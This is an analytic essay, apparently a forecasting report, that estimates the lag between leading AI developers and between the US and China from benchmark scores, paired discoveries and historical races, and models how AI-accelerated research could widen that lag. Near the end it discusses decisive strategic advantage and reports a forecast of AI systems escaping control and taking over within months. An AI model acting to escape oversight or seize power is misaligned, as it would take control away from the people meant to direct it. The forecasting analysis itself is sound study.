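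All five races were also between the same two countries, and so few others were capable of competing that the gaps would have been far longer if either had stayed out. Without the Soviet Union, Britain would have been the next country to test a fission bomb, seven years after the United States. France was the third country to launch a satellite, eight years after Sputnik, and China was the third to put a person in orbit, in 2003.

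The Soviet Union had only a small fission bomb programme during the war, and Stalin ordered a full effort in August 1945, after Hiroshima. The 49-month gap is therefore roughly how long a crash programme takes if it starts when the winner finishes. AI developers are already making a full effort, so a gap that long would need some other cause.

The table also leaves out races in which nobody finished second. During the Second World War, many American scientists believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany never got a reactor to work. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four test flights, and the programme ended. No other country has landed anyone there in the 57 years since. The Soviet Union gave up partly because coming second was worth so little, much as the models with a single prize would suggest.

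Leads in other large state projects have been both short and long. The Soviet supersonic airliner first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The Soviet space shuttle flew more than seven years after the American one and made only one flight, without a crew.

These cases suggest that when two determined rivals both finish, the second finishes between a few months and about four years after the first, with a middle value of a little over a year. The patent records and the five-team models give shorter gaps, mostly under a year, but the records leave out long gaps and the models assume equal teams. For AI developers who are already racing, a lag of three months to two years would not be surprising. A longer lag is possible if the leader has resources nobody else can match, or if the others stop, as they did after the Moon landing.

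## How close the leading AI developers are

Outsiders can measure the gap between today's AI developers because the main ones release new models every few months and anyone can run the same tests on them. Three American companies lead the field. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Opus, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI makes GPT, and Google makes Gemini. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, a French comparison by Le Recul.

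Researchers can compare AI developers by how long a rival takes to match a score, how far apart their scores are on a given date, and when each laboratory reaches the same result. These measures are better than launch dates, which alone don't show which company was ahead, but they still depend on what the companies choose to make public.

### The time a rival takes to match a score

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. We can use Epoch's list of models and release dates to work out how long each record stood before another company's public model matched it.

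| Model that set the record | Release | Score | First match by a rival | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |
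| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | None by 19 May | At least 75 days |

The median wait is about 40 days, and the record passed between OpenAI and Google four times in seven months. The last row has no end date because the next public models from OpenAI's main rivals, Claude Opus 4.7 (April) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (May), scored below GPT-5.4 Pro.

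The pattern was similar in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 169 on 23 October, so Anthropic had matched OpenAI's September model within 50 days.

These waits are less precise than they look. Epoch's uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, and GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than one point apart, so a wait of two weeks means that the two companies were level.

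Small differences in score can also produce large differences in the estimated lag. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, just short of GPT-5's 150.0. Anthropic was three and a half months behind OpenAI if we count that as a match, and six months behind if we don't, because no Anthropic model reached GPT-5's score until February 2026.

The table also measures each lead only until the first rival catches up. With more rivals, one of them will match the leader sooner, even if most are much further behind. And the method can't measure a lead that nobody has closed yet, which is the lead we most want to know about.

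### The difference in scores on one date

Comparing scores on a single date avoids that problem. On 23 October the best American models were almost level on Epoch's index. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind the two at 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had set a record of 174.

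How much time that five-point lead represents depends on how fast scores are rising. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but its best score rose by about ten points in a little over four months from April to September 2026. Five points equal a little over two months of progress at the faster pace and about five months at the slower one.

Which company leads also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. But they judged that model bad at software engineering. The version of a test can matter too. Le Recul found that many comparisons showed Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on a well-known index, using figures from an outdated version. Both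 models scored 53 on the current version.

#### A lead of two to one

The clearest case of one company being well ahead is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of them took a human professional more than 11.5 hours. People judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3 per cent of the projects, or about 99, and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8 per cent, or about 50. With 240 projects, chance can't explain a difference that large.

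Part of the gap may come from which models were compared. Anthropic compared a November model with one that OpenAI had released in September, and the table has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Spending can also affect scores. In an earlier round, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. But 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) pointed out that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had only $50.

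The lead was also very new. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, had scored only 17.9 per cent, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic went from there to twice GPT-6 Astra's score in 69 days. A rival could close the gap just as quickly or take a year, and the scores alone aren't enough to predict which.

The companies are much closer on other tests in the same table. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 65.5 per cent on a test of long software projects, and 51.4 per cent to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9 per cent on a test of business workflows. An overall index averages such results, so a large lead in one kind of work can be hard to see in it.

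### Chinese and open-weight models

Most estimates of the gap between China and the United States compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi from Moonshot and GLM from Z.ai, while the best American models are closed.

Open-weight models are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for Chinese models. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as an online service, but in April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch's list, slightly above Alibaba's best model.

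In the broadest comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or about eight points on its index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and looked up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

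Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry gives the other in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index.

| What the estimate compares | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
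| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, models released by June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Raschka's figure of 64 days is the lag on the day Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the month since. A developer that releases a model every few months looks closest on release day, so an average over time is a fairer measure.

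The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. In a 32-step simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from far fewer tests.

#### Is the gap closing?

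Reports suggest that China is catching up fast. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that China's performance gap with the US averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures.

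However, a percentage gap can shrink without the follower catching up if a test is becoming too easy. If the leader solves 90 out of 100 tasks and the follower solves 87, the follower is only about 3 per cent behind, but it fails 30 per cent more tasks and could still need months to solve the last few.

The trend is much less clear when the gap is measured in time. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen slightly from an earlier three months. On cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made a very large jump in April, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat it soon. By October the best open-weight model was still just short of GPT-5.5, which explains most of Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months.

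*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can be misleading. On one popular index, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this projection seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On that date, Raschka put Kimi three months behind.

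### Two results that both laboratories reached

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made some of the same discoveries, which allows a more direct comparison with the history of invention.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best-documented case concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. The task is to find values that meet all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, so each extra variable doubles the work.

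In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this kind of growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed *δ* above zero. A clever method could lower the multiplier of *n* in the exponent, but not below *δ*. A method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n* would refute the hypothesis.

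Both companies announced such a method on 26 October 2026. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits it to an internal Claude model working without human input. The method has no practical use, because it is faster than trying every combination only when a puzzle has more than 10^10,000 variables.

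OpenAI's proof also came from an internal model. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that both companies published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's preprint is dated 25 October, presumably when its staff finished the write-up. The model could have found the argument days or weeks earlier, so either company could have been first.

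The discoveries were probably made within days or weeks of each other, but the shared announcement date may make them look closer than they were. A company that expects a rival to publish has good reason to publish at once, and Anthropic had already held its result for ten days. There is no public evidence that either company hurried for this reason.

There is no sign that either laboratory saw the other's proof, and the results differ in that OpenAI's method also gives the number of solutions to a puzzle. But the two efforts may not have been fully independent, because both models had learned from the same published mathematics, the companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and both aimed at a famous problem. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin, who worked on the same kind of puzzle on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain, had also drawn on shared earlier work.

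The timing also suggests a common cause. If each company had been equally likely to find its proof at any time in the 27 years after 1999, the chance of both finishing within a month of each other would have been about 0.6 per cent. A much more likely explanation is that both companies' models became good enough for this kind of work in the same year.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

The other case is more important and much harder to judge. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

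The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

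Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same flaw or different flaws in different algorithms. The joint statement also doesn't show when each company made its discovery, so one could have been several months ahead of the other. The case is still good evidence that both had unreleased models capable of such work by early December, so neither was alone at that level.

Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, these two cases don't show how often such coincidences happen. Самойлова mentions that an internal OpenAI model had solved 372 mathematical problems by early October. A proper test would be to count how many problems in a set like that another laboratory's model solved within a month or two.

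### What keeps developers close

Publication is the easiest cause to observe. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that OpenAI published both its manuscript and its Lean version. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation was available by 28 November. Anyone who had failed to find the proof in 27 years could now study several versions of it. Open-weight developers go further by giving rivals the finished model.

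People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved there in 2024. Nobody can tell from such moves how much the newcomers passed on, and employees have a duty to keep trade secrets. But an experienced researcher knows which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months of work.

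Shared suppliers keep any one company from having much better equipment than the others. Nvidia sells chips to most of the American developers. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Amazon and Google build competing models and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The cloud companies earn money when Anthropic succeeds, so they have a reason to keep supplying it.

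A developer can also improve its model through distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic may redirect requests to Fable 5 that look like distillation to an older model. This precaution suggests that Anthropic thinks distillation works, but it doesn't show how much of any rival's progress comes from it. Distillation probably helps a follower catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead, because it requires a better model to copy.

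Theft could have a larger effect, but there is little public evidence of it. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Such designs, like Fuchs's drawings, would help a rival much less than a stolen model would.

### What could separate them

The United States' most obvious advantage over China is computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Smuggling makes up a little of the difference. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

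The United States has seven times as much computing power as China, but its developers have so far led by only a few months. One reason could be that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, as Bloomberg Intelligence also suggests. Another could be that they learn from what American developers publish and sell. The comparison is rough because it counts chips by country, and many chips in the United States serve ordinary businesses instead of training frontier models. If American developers kept their methods more secret, the same advantage in chips might produce a longer lead.

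The two recent discoveries show how much difference secrecy can make. OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs about 3-SAT in full, and others improved on them within weeks. Less than six weeks after the proofs appeared, the two companies announced the cryptographic weaknesses but kept the methods secret. A third laboratory now knows that the weaknesses exist, which may encourage it to look, but it has to find them on its own. Developers could also withhold the details of an important advance in training methods, and they would have no duty to announce it at all.

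Secrecy matters most when a company keeps a whole model to itself. The model behind OpenAI's 372 solutions was still unavailable to the public in late October. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. If a developer held back a model much stronger than anything on the market, the usual rankings would show the developer level with its rivals even though it was far ahead. It could also use that model for its own research, which might extend its lead.

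### Why release dates can mislead

The error in a lag based on release dates depends on how long each company waits before releasing its model:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose the leader releases its model one month before its rival does. If the leader tested its model for three months before release and the rival tested for only one, the true lag is three months. If the leader tested for one month and the rival for three, the true lag is minus one month, meaning the rival had its model first.

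Anthropic and OpenAI introduced new models within weeks of each other in the spring of 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations in early April because it thought the model too dangerous for general use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public version of Mythos, Fable 5, followed on 9 June with safeguards against hacking.

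On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162. Outsiders had been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks or more before GPT-5.5 came out, although public release dates alone would put OpenAI 47 days ahead of Anthropic at this level. None of these dates show when each company first had its model working internally, so Anthropic may not have reached this level first.

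Release delays can also make a follower look slower than it is. Gemini 4 Argon matched Fable 5.1's score on Epoch's index 42 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but Google had given Argon to partners 13 days earlier, which shortens the gap to 29 days. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised the weights for the end of the month, so dating Chinese models by the release of their weights slightly overstates their lag.

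Safeguards can also make a developer's public models look less capable than its internal ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Tests of Fable in those fields may therefore far understate what Anthropic itself can do.

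### The present lag

Public evidence suggests that the runner-up trails the leading developer by between two weeks and three and a half months. The most recent score difference, five points on Epoch's index, corresponded to a lag of a little over two months. Companies hold models back for different lengths of time, which could add or remove about two months. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore **a lag of zero to five months, with about two months most likely**, and confidence in this range is about 75 per cent. It is much less certain which company is ahead, since Anthropic leads on some tests and OpenAI on others.

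The lag between the United States and China is longer. Most estimates for Chinese open-weight models fall between two and seven months, with an average of about four on general ability. The true figure is probably a month or two higher, because Anthropic held Mythos back for about two months, while Moonshot's delay was only weeks. That suggests a lag of **three to nine months, most likely about five**, with cybersecurity in the upper half of that range.

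The estimate for the two countries deserves less confidence, perhaps 65 per cent. The paired discoveries make it unlikely that either OpenAI or Anthropic has an unreleased model far beyond the other's. No Chinese laboratory made any of these discoveries, so they provide no similar evidence about how far the best unreleased American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.

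## How a lead changes when AI speeds up AI research

The two leading AI developers are probably about two months apart. How much more the leader can do than its rival depends on how fast AI improves during those two months. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The table gives this factor for lags of two and six months.

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lag | Six-month lag |
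|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 |

The formula only works if doubling the measure of capability means something, which isn't true of scores on Epoch's index. Researchers often use effective compute, the computing power that a developer using older methods would need to build an equally good model. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, so a factor of 64 is a large gap, about the step between those two models. It doesn't make the better model 64 times as useful or its owner 64 times as powerful.

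### A rival three months behind

Suppose a developer's progress becomes four times faster once its AI can do most of its research. The leader crosses this threshold three months before its rival. The table gives progress in ordinary months, where one ordinary month is the progress a developer made in a month before crossing the threshold.

| Months since the leader crossed | Leader's position | Rival's position | Gap in ordinary months |
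|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

By the time the rival crosses, the leader has made as much progress as would ordinarily take twelve months. The gap then stops growing, because both now move at the same speed. The rival still reaches every level three months after the leader did. If capability doubled yearly at the ordinary pace, the leader's advantage would rise from a factor of 1.2 to 2.

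A further speed-up would widen the gap again. If progress became another four times faster at position 12, the leader would get there in month three and the rival in month six. The lag would still be three months, but the leader would make 48 months of ordinary progress in that time.

All this assumes that both developers move at the same speed once they reach a given level. A difference in computing power would make their speeds differ. If the rival had fewer chips for experiments and progressed only three times faster than before, it would reach the leader's month-six position five months late and the leader's month-twelve position seven months late. The leader could also sell its better model and spend the revenue on more chips. But data centres take a long time to build, so in a takeoff lasting only a few months the money would mostly help it outbid others for existing chips.

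If the leader instead sells its AI researcher to everyone on the day it has one, both developers speed up at once. The gap stays at three months of work at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in about three weeks. Theft and imitation also help the rival catch up, and secrecy makes both harder.

If research hits diminishing returns and ideas become harder to find beyond some level, the leader slows down before its rival does, and the capability gap narrows. But the rival reaches the same difficulty three months later, so it stays three months behind unless it can learn from the leader's work.

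### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, argued that one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff. By that he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He gave an improved version of the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. It runs roughly as follows:

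1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years in technology has probably been enough to dominate one's competitors.
2. When technology advances faster, the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion. In a soft takeoff, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.
3. Leads of that length are reasonably common, and one could exist in AI.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years.
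5. So there is a reasonable chance that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo supported the first premise with military examples. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. One critic replied that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied them. The critic added that the United States failed politically in Afghanistan despite a roughly 30-year lead in weapons over its opponents.

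Another commenter objected that 30 years might be enough for a large country but not for a company. A project that spends a hundred-thousandth as much as the world would have to double in size about 17 times to match it.

Paul Christiano mainly disputed the fourth premise. He argued that a company that keeps its technology to itself earns less, so it can buy fewer chips and less of what other firms have invented, and it falls behind competitors that trade. But he accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Years earlier, in a comment on Katja Grace's 2014 post, he had allowed that a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent if the value of AI research suddenly soared. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming.

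Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers now do this, which considerably weakens Christiano's objection. They can earn revenue while keeping most of their secrets, although distillation reveals some of them.

Kokotajlo eventually found a different flaw in the fourth premise, one he said none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 36 ideas that its rival lacks, and each developer gains one idea a month, the lead is three years. If both then progress ten times faster, the rival can gain 36 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 360 secret ideas.

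He compared the developers to two identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This matches the threshold example, with each developer relying on its own AI. But if a strong wind behind both cars supplies most of the acceleration, the lead in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for ideas that anybody can use. It would be stronger if Robin Hanson is right that AI advances mostly by getting many details right, because a single company is unlikely to find most of the details by itself.

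Faster research brings the leader closer to dominance only if the leader keeps the speed-up to itself. If shared progress makes everyone ten times faster, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months, while the lead needed for dominance shrinks from 30 years to three. The leader still has only about a tenth of the lead it needs.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong but the danger remained. He thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough to become dominant. He also imagined a company gaining control of its own government through lobbying rather than force. But he put the lead needed for dominance in a soft takeoff at 0.3 to 3 years, and the present lag of about two months is shorter than that.

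### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Public benchmarks can show that AI models can do parts of research. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But such tests can't show how much faster a developer's own research is going, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies.

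In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly the easy parts.

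Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude picked the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

#### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. They tentatively estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent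 of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real research.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of what makes Anthropic faster is still private.

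METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), added that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

#### A different explanation

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This could have a cause other than AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

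After METR's findings came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes by a pseudonymous writer, broke this trend down by company. The 2024 jump came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models didn't show a similar jump until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up about twofold, once. On this reading, METR's findings may reflect Anthropic's late gains from reasoning training more than AI's help with research.

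METR's 80 per cent estimate supports the opposite view, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, so outsiders can't settle the question. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is a real case of one developer crossing a threshold before another. OpenAI pulled ahead, and Anthropic caught up after its own speed-up more than a year later. In the simple model Anthropic would have stayed behind, but it caught up because its pace was slightly higher than OpenAI's both before and after their jumps.

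The scores also suggest that OpenAI has been progressing quickly. In late 2025, Anthropic's public models were three and a half to six months behind OpenAI's. If OpenAI had moved at Anthropic's old pace, a year at twice that pace would have gained Anthropic twelve months on OpenAI and put it at least six months ahead. But in October 2026 the two companies' best public models had the same score, so OpenAI must have been moving faster than Anthropic used to, whatever the reason.

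#### From twice the progress to ten times the researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, the methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

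Better methods take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same number of chips, going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on about 10 times the labour, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

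The result depends heavily on the square root, which treats labour and computing power as equally important. Under that assumption, a developer needs about 6 times the labour to go 2.5 times as fast. It needs about 4 times if labour accounts for two thirds of the result, and about 16 times if labour accounts for one third. The staff's own figure is weak support, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. An estimate from before April 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6, so if the later figures are right, the change was very rapid.

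#### Forecasts from the same numbers

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts only slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but its forecasters changed their minds after METR's study. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines METR's doubling with its 80 per cent figure and concludes that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of the project's August model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

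They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down by much. They define it as the point where a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this date by several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
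| Extending the recent growth in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The forecasts draw heavily on data from a single company, and METR's study influenced the forecasters more than anything else, so the forecasts are less independent of one another than they look. If METR measured something other than AI's contribution, several of the forecast dates would move together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

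Christiano has also changed his mind about how soon this could happen. He now expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This forecast is about AI escaping control, not about whether one developer will leave the others behind.

### How far the loop could go

In the threshold example, a three-month lag becomes a larger capability gap with each new speed-up. Whether speed-ups keep coming depends on how much better AI software gets each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling the total effort makes the software exactly twice as good, capability keeps doubling at a steady pace. If it makes the software four times as good, each doubling of capability takes about 29 per cent less time than the last.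 If it makes the software only 1.4 times as good, each doubling of capability takes twice as long as the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that the evidence on past research is compatible with the accelerating case, even without new chips. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often takes a lot of computing power, but they think developers could find ways round both obstacles. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

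In the fourfold case, if the first doubling took three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over ten months. A leader three months ahead would then be infinitely far ahead by the end, which is absurd. Toby Ord, also writing for Forethought, points out that the calculation leaves out the time each trip round the loop takes. He calls this the generation time, and growth can't become infinite unless it rapidly approaches zero.

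A minimum doubling time limits the advantage that a lag can produce. If capability can never double in less than a month, a two-month lag makes the leader at most four times as capable as the follower, and a three-month lag at most eight times. If the minimum is one week, a two-month lag could make the leader several hundred times as capable. How quickly developers can train and test a new system may therefore matter more for the leader's advantage than how long the intelligence explosion lasts.

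Another objection is that some of the measured gains from better methods came from having more chips, and would not continue on a fixed number. This is because some methods help small models a little and large models a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He asks them to publish data that would test this. He also expects shortages of training data to slow an explosion without preventing it.

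### Will the present lag widen, hold or close?

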